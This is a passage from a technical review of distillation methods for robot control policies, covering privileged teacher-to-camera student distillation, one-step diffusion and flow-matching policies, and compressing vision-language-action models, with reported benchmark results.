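Memory can narrow the gap, because an earlier image may have shown the cup. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when it does. In the paper's model, each observation identifies the true state of the world except with some small probability δ, when it may mislead. If the world changes predictably, each new observation adds to what the earlier ones established, and a student with enough memory loses only an amount on the order of δ, however long the task. If the world also changes at random, old observations go out of date. In the worst case, the difference in behavior between the teacher and the best possible student then grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps, until the two behave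 almost entirely differently.

Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walkers fit this. Without noise, a student distilled with DAgger did better than reinforcement learning from images on all three tasks and took less time to train. When they added random noise to the motors of a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog, reinforcement learning did better at the higher noise levels. Real motors are noisy and real feet slip, so this is evidence against using distillation on real robots, although they did not test on hardware.

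They also found that cloned students fell further behind their teachers in longer episodes. Foster and colleagues had seen no such trend in similar walking tasks, but their students received the same inputs as their teachers. Errors may therefore compound more because students lack some of their teachers' inputs than because they have too few recordings.

One response is to train a teacher that is easier to copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) reduces the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those a student would choose. Song and colleagues trained teachers with more motor noise than the student would face, and some produced better students than a teacher trained for the student's exact conditions. VIRAL's teacher has no camera, but its reward includes an "object in view" term for keeping the next object between the robot's hands as it approaches. *Distilling Realizable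 Students from Unrealizable Teachers* leaves the teacher unchanged and instead chooses when the student queries it and which states the student's episodes restart from.

Language models can have the same problem. Some developers distill a model from a copy of itself that has the worked solution in its prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this practice, describes experiments in which it made reasoning models up to 17 percent worse in relative terms. *DOPD* (2026) uses the term "privilege illusion" for cases where a teacher seems better because it has extra information, not because it is more capable. Developers of language models can avoid this by giving teacher and student the same prompt, but a robot's camera will never supply the exact positions and contact forces available in simulation.

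### Reinforcement learning after distillation

In DoorMan, the teachers succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time on three types of door in simulation, while the students distilled from them leveled off at 50 to 70 percent. To close this gap, Xue and colleagues added a third phase in which the student practised by itself.

The method, group relative policy optimization, is common in the training of language models. The student attempts the task many times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

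advantage = (reward of this attempt − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. The reward is mostly 1 for getting through the door and 0 for failing, with small penalties for rough movement. If half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1; if only one in ten succeeds, its advantage is +3. If none succeeds, the student has nothing to learn from, so it must first learn through distillation to manage the task occasionally.

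After this phase the students succeeded in 80.8 to 85.8 percent of attempts, about as often as their teachers. They had also learned behaviors their teachers never demonstrated, such as keeping the door handle in the camera's view. On real doors the policy succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for expert operators and 60 percent for novices. The 3-point lead over the experts is too small to mean much, but the policy was substantially faster, taking about a quarter less time than they did.

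Others have since built reinforcement learning into the student's training. Raj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, taught two G1 robots to carry furniture together through narrow corridors. Their student reached 78.4 percent in simulation after distillation, and 91.5 percent after further training on human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. On the real robots it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. Two expert operators managed 18, but needed twice as long. Wang and colleagues combined the phases, training the student on

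loss = λ × (reinforcement learning loss) + (1 − λ) × (imitation loss)

and raising λ to 0.9, so that imitation had only a tenth of the weight by the end.

### Training without a teacher

If the student ends up learning from rewards anyway, it may not need a teacher. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. Its method, DRIFT, trains the camera policy directly by reinforcement learning in simulation.

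Training from images is usually too slow because the policy has to learn to see while it learns to act. DRIFT uses an image encoder already trained on natural images and keeps it frozen, so the computer doesn't have to calculate updates to the encoder and can process each image once and reuse the result. Training still uses some privileged information, because a second network called the critic estimates future reward from the exact simulator state. The engineers discard the critic before deployment.

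Both methods used the same student architecture and frozen encoder, and each had 150 GPU-hours in total, which for distillation included training the teacher. The distilled student learned with DAgger. The team then ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a wrist-mounted camera, for 30 trials each on the first two tasks and 20 on the third.

| Task | Direct RL, simulation | Direct RL, real arm | Distillation, simulation | Distillation, real arm |
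|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg with 2 mm of clearance | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% |
| Push a T-shaped block into position (Push-T) | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Pick up a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |

On the real arm, that is 20 pegs against 7 and 23 blocks against 9, differences far too large for luck in the trials to explain. The effect of luck in training is less certain. Marangola and colleagues trained each method three times and reported each method's best run on the real robot, so the table doesn't show how much real performance varies between runs.

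The realizability gap can't explain most of the difference, since it should already appear in simulation, where the distilled students were only slightly worse. They fell further behind when conditions changed. In simulated tests with heavier objects, shifted cameras, unfamiliar starting positions or sudden pushes, they lost about 42 percent of their success rate, while the DRIFT policies lost about 14 percent. Even on the easy task, when the real arm had to pick up four objects that differed from the training cube, DRIFT succeeded 89 percent of the time and distillation 50 percent.

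It is not settled why imitation produces less robust policies. A plausible reason is that the imitation loss penalizes a one-millimetre error equally whether or not it makes the peg miss the hole, while reinforcement learning penalizes only errors that affect the outcome. Researchers have reported a similar pattern in language models, where reinforcement learning often generalizes better than training on examples.

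### How far three tabletop tasks generalize

DRIFT was compared with the two-phase recipe of 2020, in which the distilled students did not practise by themselves. Nobody has run the same test against students that do so in a third phase, as DoorMan's did. Both sets of results suggest that a policy benefits from learning by reward with its own sensors, but they differ on whether it should learn from a teacher first.

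The compute budget was also small. VIRAL's 64 GPUs would use up its 150 GPU-hours in about two hours and twenty minutes. VIRAL's distilled student transferred to a real humanoid with 92 percent success, so distillation can work on hardware. It may need more simulated variety than 150 GPU-hours can provide. If so, DRIFT's advantage would shrink for well-funded teams and remain for small ones.

Exploration is the main reason to doubt that direct training would work for humanoids yet. Each of the three tabletop tasks is short and uses a single arm bolted in place. In VIRAL, even a teacher with perfect information failed when it had no human demonstrations to start from or too few GPUs. A camera policy would have to explore with slower simulation and worse information. DRIFT's lightweight rendering and frozen encoder reduce these disadvantages, but it is unknown by how much on a long task.

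DRIFT is also fragile. When Marangola and colleagues replaced its encoder with each of two larger ones, success on the peg task fell only to about 73 percent in simulation, but on the real arm it fell to 3 percent with one and 10 percent with the other, both below the distilled student's 23 percent. The choice of encoder mattered at least as much as the choice of training method.

However, DRIFT's lead was largest on tasks that required precise contact, which resemble factory assembly more than picking up a cube does. A teacher now looks unnecessary, and possibly harmful, for short manipulation tasks of this kind, but the successful systems described here for long humanoid tasks all used one.

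### The same team trains the teacher

In each of these projects, the same people built the teacher and distilled it, so distillation was part of developing the capability and did not transfer it to anyone else. Distillation also took substantial hardware, with VIRAL's student phase using four times as many GPUs as its teacher phase.

An outsider would gain little from the teacher alone, because it needs exact object positions and contact forces, which in practice only a matching simulator supplies. They would gain more from taking the student, which needs only a camera and a robot of the right type.

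VIRAL's published recipe has spread beyond the team that developed it. Raj and colleagues at George Mason University adopted it within about a year, starting from pretrained NVIDIA models. They still had to design rewards, generate corridors, record pairs of operators in virtual reality and train their own teacher. The VIRAL team doubts that this is the easiest way to get a single skill. In its experience, a few days of good human demonstrations can often beat months of engineering in simulation.

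## What is lost when a diffusion or flow-matching policy is made faster?

Often, very little is lost. Diffusion and flow-matching policies compute each action chunk in ten to a hundred small steps, and distillation can reduce these to one. This typically makes the computation three to ten times faster and barely changes the success rate on simple tasks. The losses are clearest on tasks that require precision or that people demonstrated in different ways, and newer methods have reduced these losses.

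### From noise to an action chunk

To train a diffusion policy, engineers take a recorded chunk *a*, add random noise ε to it and train the network to estimate that noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step Diffusion Policy*, describe this as

noisy chunk = α × *a* + σ × ε

loss = ‖ estimated noise − ε ‖²

The network also receives the observation and the noise level, which sets α and σ. The chunk is almost intact at the lowest noise level and almost entirely noise at the highest. To act, the policy starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Diffusion Policy, the 2023 system by Cheng Chi and colleagues on which much of this work builds, does this 100 times per chunk. A common variant takes 10 to 15 larger steps.

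A flow-matching policy learns a direction of travel instead. Machado, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing With Purpose*, give the standard version. Training mixes noise and action along a straight line,

x = τ × *a* + (1 − τ) × ε,

where τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (action). The velocity along this line is always *a* − ε, so the network v minimizes

loss = ‖ v(x, τ; observation) − (*a* − ε) ‖².

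To act, the policy draws new noise and follows dx/dτ = v(x, τ; observation) from τ = 0 to τ = 1. A computer does this in finite steps, each time adding the step size times the current velocity to x. A step size of 0.1 gives ten steps, which is the usual number in VLAs.

### Left or right of a box

Suppose a box stands between the gripper and the cup. Half the demonstrations pass 10 centimetres to the left of its center and half pass 10 centimetres to the right. A policy trained with a squared-error loss to make a single guess would again predict the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the box.

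The flow-matching loss is also a squared error, but the network receives the partly formed chunk x, which gradually reveals which way this attempt is going. The best possible prediction is

v(x, τ) = (average of the actions compatible with x − x) / (1 − τ),

with each action weighted by how probable it is given x. At τ = 0 the chunk is pure noise and both sides are equally likely, so the velocity points towards the middle. Later, a chunk that lies slightly to the right is more likely to have come from a demonstration on the right, and the velocity carries it further that way. About half of all starting points end up on each side.

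This works only if the policy takes enough steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the starting point is 5 centimetres to the right, ten steps with the exact velocity end 10 centimetres to the right, but two steps end only 4.6 centimetres to the right. A single step ends at 0 from any starting point, and the gripper hits the box. Simply skipping steps therefore brings back the average. If all the demonstrations for an observation agree, though, there is only one possible action, and a single step lands on it exactly.

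### What the steps cost

Each step needs the result of the one before, so even a faster computer can't run them in parallel. In a VLA, the large vision-language part runs once per chunk of actions, and a smaller action network runs at every step. In *SnapFlow*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 274 milliseconds per chunk for π0.5 with ten steps on a data-center GPU, and 81 milliseconds with one step. So each step takes about 21 milliseconds, and everything else takes about 60. *MambaAct* (2026) attributes 70 percent of π0.5's delay to the ten steps. For SmolVLA, an open VLA with about 450 million parameters, the figure is 86 percent. All of these times are longer on a robot's own computer.

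At 50 actions a second, a robot carries out about 14 actions in 274 milliseconds, all based on an older image. This matters most when something moves. Wang and colleagues pulled a milk carton away each time a robot arm tried to grasp it. A ten-step diffusion policy still got the carton into its box in 8 of 10 attempts, and a one-step version did so in all 10. The difference could be luck, especially as a person moved the carton by hand. The gain in speed is clearer, since in attempts where both policies succeeded, loading a pod into a coffee machine took 55 seconds with ten steps and 30 with one.

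Imitation policies often benefit from long action chunks. Speed is still useful with long chunks, because a faster policy starts each one from a more recent image.

### Consistency distillation

Prasad, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Policy*, trained a student to jump from any point on the teacher's path straight to the end. Take a noisy chunk and let the teacher remove one step's worth of noise. The chunks before and after this step lie on the same path, so the student should turn both into the same finished chunk. The loss is

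α × distance(result from the noisier chunk, result from the cleaner one) + β × distance(result from a noised demonstration, the demonstration),

where α and β are weights that the engineers choose. The first term needs the teacher's weights, because the teacher has to run at intermediate noise levels. The second needs the original demonstrations. The student also starts as a copy of the teacher's network.

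On a laptop GPU, the time per chunk fell from 192 milliseconds with 15 steps to 21 milliseconds with one step. The student can also take three steps, adding a little noise back after each, which takes roughly twice as long as one step.

The demonstrations make the student less dependent on a good teacher. In a task that involved fitting a square nut, the teacher succeeded 84 percent of the time and its student 88 percent. This helps engineers who can't test every teacher thoroughly, but it also means that the student learns the task partly from the demonstrations rather than entirely from the teacher.

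### Matching the teacher's distribution

Wang and colleagues' method, OneDP, doesn't follow the teacher's path at all. The student turns noise into an action in one step, and training makes its actions more probable under the teacher. The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence taken over the student's own actions:

loss = average over the student's actions of log( P(action | student) / P(action | teacher) ).

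In the box example, a student that passes on both sides equally often has a loss of 0. One that always passes on the left has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. One that drives into the box has an enormous loss, because the teacher almost never does so. The loss therefore penalizes averaging two good strategies much more heavily than dropping one of them.

Nobody can easily compute these probabilities for a diffusion model, but training only needs the direction in which they increase, called the score. The teacher's noise estimate supplies it, since

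score = − estimated noise / σ.

A second diffusion network, trained alongside the student, estimates the score of the student's actions. At each training step, the engineers add noise to an action from the student and adjust the student according to the difference between the teacher's score and the second network's. This requires the teacher's weights and recorded observations, but not the recorded actions.

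Distillation took 20 passes through the data in simulation and 100 for the real robot, compared with 1,000 to train the teacher. Wang and colleagues estimate that it adds 2 to 10 percent to the original training. In their tests, Consistency Policy needed 450 passes. The undistilled diffusion policies failed every attempt on all six simulated tasks when run for a single step.

### Self-distillation

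A policy can also learn to take large steps from its own small ones. Li, Sun and Chen (2026), in *One-Step Flow Policy*, train a network u to predict the average velocity between two times, τ and a later time r. With τ = 0 and r = 1, a single step covers the whole path:

action = noise + u(noise, 0, 1).

Nobody knows the correct average velocity in advance, so the method, OFP, builds a target during training. It takes a point x on the line between noise and demonstration, moves a little way along the line, and lets a slowly updated copy of the network predict the rest of the way to r. The target is

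target = (predicted endpoint − x) / (r − τ),

and the consistency loss is the squared difference between u and this target. The full loss is

ordinary flow-matching loss + λ₁ × consistency loss + λ₂ × guidance loss.

The guidance loss compares the velocities predicted with and without the observation, and pushes the one-step action further in the direction indicated by the observation. OFP needs demonstrations but no separate teacher. When it runs, it starts from the unexecuted part of the previous chunk, mixed with noise. This shortens the distance to cover and should also help the robot stay on the side of the box it has already chosen.

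One-step MeanFlow policies learn the same average velocity from an equation. By definition, (r − τ) × u is the total movement between τ and r. Differentiating this with respect to τ gives

u = v + (r − τ) × du/dτ,

where v is the ordinary velocity, and training pulls the network's output towards the right-hand side. This also requires only demonstrations. The derivative makes training memory-intensive, so Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OMP*, offer a version that estimates it from two nearby points. On one real-robot task this reduced memory use from 26.7 to 19.2 gigabytes, while the average success rate in simulation fell from 82.3 to 80.8 percent.

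SnapFlow, the method of Luan and colleagues, applies self-distillation to a finished VLA. The model takes two half-size steps, and training teaches it to reach the same endpoint in one, with a target velocity of

(first velocity + second velocity) / 2.

Half of the training examples use this target, and the other half use the ordinary flow-matching loss on demonstrations, which keeps the small steps accurate. The vision-language part stays frozen. Training π0.5 this way took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

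### Speed and success before and after

| Method | Steps | Time per chunk | Success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency Policy | 15 → 1 | 192 → 21 ms | 80% → 80% | Clearing up trash, real arm, 10 trials |
| OneDP | 10 → 1 | 66 → 7 ms | 80% → 90% | Coffee machine, real arm, 20 trials |
| OFP | 100 → 1 | 3,226 → 18 ms | 66% → 72% | 56 simulated tasks |
| SnapFlow on π0.5 | 10 → 1 | 274 → 83 ms | 97.75% → 98.75% | 40 simulated tasks, 400 trials |

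The times for OneDP exclude the 9 milliseconds spent processing the camera images. OFP has no slower version, so its "before" figures are for DP3, a diffusion policy that takes three-dimensional point clouds as input.

The reported speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. Chen, Ma and Zhao (2026) report in *Mean-Flow based One-Step Vision-Language-Action* that their policy generated actions 83.9 times faster than Diffusion Policy on real robots, but only 8.7 times faster than SmolVLA. OFP's 183-fold gain is relative to DP3 with 100 steps, although DP3 scored almost as well with ten (65 percent instead of 66). Ten steps would take DP3 roughly 320 milliseconds, so OFP is about 18 times faster than this more sensible baseline.

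None of the success-rate gains in the table is strong evidence that a faster policy is better than its teacher. On the coffee machine, OneDP succeeded two more times than its teacher in 20 attempts. SnapFlow succeeded in 395 of 400 attempts, and its teacher in 391. OFP's lead over DP3 is larger, but the two also use different network architectures.

### Precise tasks

Consistency Policy's success rate did not fall in simulation when lifting a block or picking up a can. On the more delicate task of hanging up a tool, it fell from 79 to 70 percent with one step, but only to 77 percent with three. The other clear loss was on a longer task, where the rate of completing four kitchen chores in sequence fell from 98 to 93 percent. A real mobile robot heating broccoli in a microwave succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with Consistency Policy and 5 of 10 with the slower policy, a difference too small to count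 as a loss.

MeanFlow policies also do worst on the harder tasks, at least in their simplest form. Fang and colleagues compared an existing MeanFlow policy, MP1, with their own version, which adds a loss on the direction of the predicted velocity. The added loss raised success from 88 to 90 percent on easy tasks and from 67 to 78 percent on the hardest group. On a real robot, success on a slip-ring task rose from 55 to 70 percent.

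Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that averaging a velocity over time smooths out fine corrections, but an exact average velocity would still lead to exactly the right action. They also show that the squared error corrects the velocity's direction only weakly when the velocity is small, and they link this to slow, careful movements. But this velocity leads from noise to action, so it is small when the random noise is close to the right action, and that has little to do with how fast the robot is moving.

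### Averaging across strategies

Li and colleagues attribute Consistency Policy's losses to a different problem. They argue that when several strategies fit an observation, a student trained to match paths tends to blend them. They say OneDP avoids this by concentrating on one strategy, which makes its behavior less varied.

Some of the best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' simulations, though they did not design them to test this. For each of two tasks, they had one set of demonstrations from skilled people only and another from people of mixed skill, who presumably moved in more varied ways. The percentages are success rates over 500 attempts.

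| Task | Demonstrators | Teacher | Consistency Policy, three steps | OneDP, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut | Skilled | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Fitting a square nut | Mixed | 81% | 71% | 77% |
| Moving objects with two arms | Skilled | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| Moving objects with two arms | Mixed | 68% | 37% | 72% |

With skilled demonstrators, Consistency Policy lost 3 or 4 percentage points of success, but with mixed ones it lost 10 and 31. OneDP lost much less with mixed demonstrators. The larger losses are what one would expect if Consistency Policy blends different strategies, but mixed demonstrations also contain more clumsy movements, which could be harder to copy for other reasons. The Consistency Policy numbers also come from Wang and colleagues, who developed the competing OneDP. They measured 78 percent success for a single step on the square nut task with skilled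 demonstrators, while Prasad and colleagues, who developed Consistency Policy, measured 92 percent.

Li and colleagues' tests of OFP's components support the same conclusion. On seven simulated tasks, OFP without the guidance loss scored 68.7 percent with one step and 72.3 percent with four. With the guidance loss, it scored 71.4 and 72.6 percent, so the loss removed most of the penalty for using a single step. They infer from such success rates that the guidance loss prevents blending. Nobody has measured blending directly, for example by counting how often a student still passes the box on each side.

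It is also unclear how much a robot loses by having only one strategy. Wang and colleagues tested a version of OneDP that receives no noise, so it always responds to the same observation in the same way. Its average success rate in simulation was 82.6 percent, compared with 84.3 for the version with noise and 82.9 for the teacher. If a robot only has to get past the box, always going left is good enough. Variety would matter more if engineers later wanted to improve the student by reinforcement learning, which needs different behaviors to compare.

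### A benchmark with little to choose between

The results for π0.5 may be weaker evidence than they seem that large models lose nothing. Luan and colleagues ran the original π0.5 for a single step without retraining, and it scored 96.75 percent on the LIBERO benchmark, one point below the ten-step version. In the example with the box, that shortcut would have failed every time. It probably worked here because the demonstrations in LIBERO mostly agree on what to do in a given situation, so their average is a good action. If so, LIBERO can't show whether a distilled model preserves distinct strategies.

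Luan and colleagues also report that the distilled π0.5's squared error against the recorded actions was 34 percent lower than the original's. But squared error can favor a policy that averages the recorded actions. If half the recordings pass the box on the left and half on the right, a policy that does the same will often choose the opposite side from the recording it is compared with. Its expected squared error is twice that of a policy that averages the two paths and drives into the box. The lower error may reflect a real improvement, but it doesn't rule out a loss of variety.

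RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks with varied lighting, clutter and table heights, is a harder test for large models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on four of its tasks with several one-step methods. OFP had an average success rate of 94.7 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for the ten-step original, but three other methods that train without a separate teacher scored between 79 and 87 percent. The largest drop was in passing a microphone from one hand to the other, where success fell from 91 percent to as low as 74 percent. Large models can therefore become much less reliable when engineers use the wrong method to make them faster.

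The loss also depends on how many tasks one network has to learn. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the two distilled policies, Consistency Policy and OneDP, lost about 3 points and 1 point on seven tasks for which each network learned a single skill. They lost about 13 and 4 points on the 49 tasks of the Meta-World benchmark, which a single network had to learn together. The larger losses could arise because the network has more behaviors to keep apart or because it has less capacity for each, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

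The same difference may explain why the two groups got opposite results when comparing the MeanFlow policy MP1 with DP3. Li and colleagues found that MP1 scored 57 percent and DP3 66 percent. Fang and colleagues, who trained a separate network for each task, found that MP1 scored 79 percent and DP3 69 percent. Engineers have to test a faster policy on the intended tasks to know what it will lose.

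There is even less evidence from real robots. OFP's results all come from simulation. Luan and colleagues used the one-step π0.5 to have a two-armed humanoid take products from a pharmacy shelf, but they recorded only nine episodes across both versions of the policy and treat them as a demonstration.

### Speeding up a model one already has

Someone who has a policy's weights can make the policy faster with little compute, even if they did not develop it. Luan and colleagues work at Chinese and British universities, and they could distill π0.5 because Physical Intelligence had released its weights. The distillation took twelve hours on one GPU, a very small fraction of the compute needed to pretrain a VLA.

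Somebody who can only buy finished action chunks from a company gains little from these methods. Consistency Policy and OneDP need the teacher's response to partly noisy chunks, which the company has no reason to provide. OFP and MeanFlow policies don't need a teacher, so they also offer no special way to extract a skill from one. An outsider could record the company's chunks and use them as demonstrations, but that is ordinary behavior cloning, with its compounding errors. The student would run quickly, but getting good data, the difficult part, would be no easier.

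Faster policies can still help capability spread by lowering the hardware requirements for people who already have the weights. Prasad and colleagues ran their faster policy on a laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory, where the 100-step version of Diffusion Policy took about a second and a half per chunk. The benefit is smaller for VLAs. After distillation, π0.5's vision-language part takes most of the remaining 83 milliseconds, and the model still has more than 2 billion parameters, which must all fit in the robot's computer.

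## Can large robot models and groups of specialists be distilled into one smaller model?

Large robot models and groups of specialists can largely be distilled into one smaller model, though the results are best for narrow sets of tasks. In simulation, a student with 1/44 of its teacher's parameters nearly matched the teacher's performance. Distillation worked less well for merging the specialists for three large benchmarks into one network, where it closed only 50 to 70 percent of the gap between the student and the specialists. On real robots, students have matched their specialists on a handful of tasks, but there is little evidence yet that extreme compression works outside simulation.

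### What a student can copy from a VLA

VLAs differ mostly in how they generate movement. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, treats an action as seven extra words, and its language model picks one of 256 values for each word. π0.5 instead has a separate action network that uses flow matching.

When the teacher reaches for a cup, the simplest thing for the student to copy is the final action. A flow-matching student can also learn the velocity the teacher would use at each step between noise and action, which provides several corrections per chunk instead of one. A student can also learn to reproduce the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer and may encode where the cup is. Engineers can add information that doesn't come from the teacher, such as a written description of each image ("the gripper is closing around the cup").

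Someone with only query access to the teacher is limited to copying its final actions, though an unrelated model can add the descriptions.

### Compressing a VLA 44 times

*Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* presents VLA-AD, a method that combines copied actions with written descriptions. The researchers, from University College London and Oxford, ran a teacher model on simulated LIBERO tasks and kept only the successful episodes. Simple rules sorted every frame into one of nine phases, such as approaching, grasping or placing. A vision-language model then described each frame in a few sentences, using the vocabulary of its phase. A half-open drawer looks the same whether the arm is opening or closing it, so for such movements the vision-language model received five frames and identified the direction of motion.

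The student learned to predict the teacher's next five actions, with

total loss = loss with the description + α × loss without it.

The second term is there because the student has only images and the instruction to work from when the robot runs, without descriptions. The student had 158 million parameters. The success rates below are averages over three groups of ten tasks, with 200 trials per group.

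| Teacher | Teacher's success | Student without descriptions | Student with descriptions | Decisions per second, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 7 billion parameters | 74.0% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 3.8 → 12.5 |
| π0.5, 4 billion parameters | 90.5% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 5.8 → 13.2 |

With OpenVLA as the teacher, nearly all the benefit of the descriptions came from one group, LIBERO-Goal, where success rose from 61 to 79.5 percent. Matching OpenVLA also depended on choosing the best α for each group from its test results. On LIBERO-Object, the other three values tried gave 55.5 to 57 percent, below the 62 percent without descriptions. The researchers reused the chosen values for π0.5, which makes that comparison fairer.

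The student beat π0.5 by 6.5 points on LIBERO-Object and 6 points on LIBERO-Spatial, and trailed it by half a point on LIBERO-Goal. But this teacher performed unusually badly. A π0.5 specialist that Ni and colleagues tested averaged 98.3 percent on the same three groups, compared with the student's 94.5. The tests also left out LIBERO-10, the group with the longest tasks, where compounding errors reduce performance most.

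### Three specialists in one network

Ni and colleagues, at Huawei and Tsinghua University, merged specialists for three simulated benchmarks into one student model. They used 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, including the long ones, and 50 shorter tasks from Meta-World. In CALVIN, the third benchmark, the robot must follow five instructions in a row in a scene that the student never saw in training. The specialists and the student were all versions of π0.5, so the student is smaller than the three specialists together but no smaller than any one of them.

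The student first trained on about 19,400 demonstrations from all three benchmarks. Distillation then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. The student attempts 64 episodes on each benchmark.
2. At every observation, the specialist for that benchmark supplies its velocity at each intermediate point on the student's path from noise to action.
3. The student's weights change once, to reduce the squared difference between its velocities and the specialist's.

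This amounts to 5,120 episodes per benchmark. CALVIN counted twice as much in the loss as each of the others.

| Benchmark | Specialist | Student before distillation | Student after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.0% | 53.2% | 75.7% | 50% |
| Meta-World | 76.2% | 38.0% | 60.6% | 59% |
| CALVIN, all five instructions | 86.8% | 39.5% | 72.9% | 71% |

The averages combine very different results. On LIBERO-Object, the student matched its specialist, and both scored 98.4 percent. On LIBERO-10, the student improved from 9 to 46.4 percent, but the specialist scored 97 percent.

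The remaining gap doesn't seem to come from merging three specialists into one network. Ni and colleagues also distilled each specialist into its own student, with the same 5,120 episodes, and those students did worse than the merged one on all three benchmarks (70.7, 48.0 and 64.0 percent). More training might therefore help more than separate networks would. However, every student started from the same jointly trained network, so the comparison can't show whether that earlier joint training had already done harm.

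Surprisingly, success on LIBERO-10 rose more when CALVIN counted double than when LIBERO did. It was 17.4 percent when all three benchmarks counted equally, 26.2 percent when LIBERO counted double, and 46.4 percent when CALVIN did. Practice on CALVIN's long sequences may carry over to long LIBERO tasks. But Ni and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

### Who acts, and whose path the specialist corrects

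On-policy distillation corrects the mistakes a student makes from one decision to the next, but a flow-matching student can also make mistakes within a single decision, as it turns noise into an action. If the student's partly formed action chunk goes left of a box and the teacher's goes right, the teacher's velocities along the teacher's path may do little to correct the student. Ni and colleagues tested the two choices separately, with the same loss throughout.

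| Who moves the robot | Whose path the specialist labels | LIBERO | Meta-World | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Specialist's | 69.3% | 57.4% | 63.2% |
| Specialist | Student's | 68.5% | 58.4% | 62.2% |
| Student | Specialist's | 63.4% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Student | Student's | 75.7% | 60.6% | 72.9% |

On LIBERO, letting the student move the robot raised success by 7 points when the specialist labeled the student's paths, but lowered it by 6 points when the specialist labeled its own paths. The same reversal appeared at three earlier checkpoints. On CALVIN, the student also did much better when it supplied both the situations and the paths. So training on the student's own situations, as DAgger does, may not be enough for a flow-matching policy.

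Meta-World is an exception to this pattern. Training entirely on the specialist's behavior gave 62.1 percent, averaged over the last three checkpoints, while training entirely on the student's gave 57.9 percent. This may be because Meta-World's tasks are short, so errors have less time to compound. The scores are also noisy, and one version's score fell by nearly 7 points between its last two checkpoints.

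One of Ni and colleagues' baselines is the most relevant result for someone without the specialists' weights. The student still acted, but the specialist supplied only finished action chunks, which the student learned by ordinary flow matching. The student scored 69.0 percent on LIBERO, 57.2 on Meta-World and 68.1 on CALVIN, closing about 35, 50 and 60 percent of the gaps. Access to the weights helped, but query access was enough for most of the improvement.

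### Specialists trained on real robots

Two years earlier, *RLDG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) had tested on hardware whether specialists could teach a general model. It used reinforcement learning to train small policies on a real Franka arm, each for a single job such as plugging in one type of connector. It then fine-tuned OpenVLA and Octo, another open robot model, on recordings of the trained specialists at work, which is ordinary behavior cloning with a better demonstrator.

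The recordings were much more effective training data than human demonstrations. OpenVLA needed 45 recordings to plug in a VGA connector every time, compared with 300 human demonstrations. With 150 recordings covering three types of connector, it also succeeded every time with a USB-C connector it had never handled. With human demonstrations, its success rate leveled off at 90 percent, even after 900.

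To find out why, Xu and colleagues replaced each action in the human recordings with the one a specialist would have chosen in that situation. This produced most of the improvement, so the specialists' advantage came more from their actions than from the situations they reached. People tended to make small, hesitant movements near the hole, while the specialists moved firmly towards it.

The students also performed better than their teachers when conditions changed. When Xu and colleagues replaced the object and the background in a pick-and-place task, the specialist's successes fell from 20 in 20 trials to 1, while the OpenVLA student succeeded 10 times. But the students were slower and sometimes let go of objects too early. Reinforcement learning had rewarded speed, so the specialist released an object as soon as it cleared the edge of the bowl, and the students copied this with less exact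 timing.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, later extended this approach to longer tasks with two Franka arms, such as bagging groceries and clearing a table. π0.5, fine-tuned on 50 to 100 human demonstrations per task, succeeded in at most a third of attempts. The researchers then added small specialist policies, trained with reinforcement learning, that took over at difficult moments such as the final insertion of a peg. With these specialists, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials of every task, but it moved jerkily, and the researchers wanted a single policy.

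Cloning ten successful episodes of the two-armed peg task cut success from 100 to 60 percent, and the student copied the jerkiness too. Each recording contained just one of the many actions the specialist might have taken, including its random wobbles. Jiang and colleagues' method, REPAIR, instead asks the specialist for eight candidate chunks in each recorded situation. The specialist's critic scores them, and the student learns from all eight with

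weight of candidate *i* = exp(scoreᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / 0.1),

where a score is the number of standard deviations above the average of the eight. A lead of a tenth of a standard deviation makes a candidate count about 2.7 times as much. With the same ten episodes, this raised success to 90 percent. Ten more episodes, in which the student acted alone and the specialist only provided labels, brought it to 100 percent. Without any episodes of the student acting, it took 50 specialist episodes to reach the same level, and on table clearing even 50 gave only 90 percent.

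The final policies succeeded in all 30 trials on each of the six tasks and moved much more smoothly than the specialists. A policy that fails once in 20 attempts would pass 30 straight trials about a fifth of the time, so these results don't show that the policies never fail. They are still the strongest real-robot evidence that a VLA can learn its specialists' skills. The specialists covered only a few short phases that people had marked in advance, a far narrower job than the more than 120 tasks that Ni and colleagues' student had to learn.

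### Copying hidden states instead of actions

The teacher can also be the smaller model. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *VITA-VLA*, started with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that had never controlled a robot and a small robot policy called Seer. In the alignment stage, they trained a few added components of the large model to minimize

‖ M(student's hidden state) − teacher's hidden state ‖²,

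where M is a small network that converts between the two formats. They then attached Seer's own decoder, which turns hidden states into movements, and fine-tuned the combined model on demonstrations.

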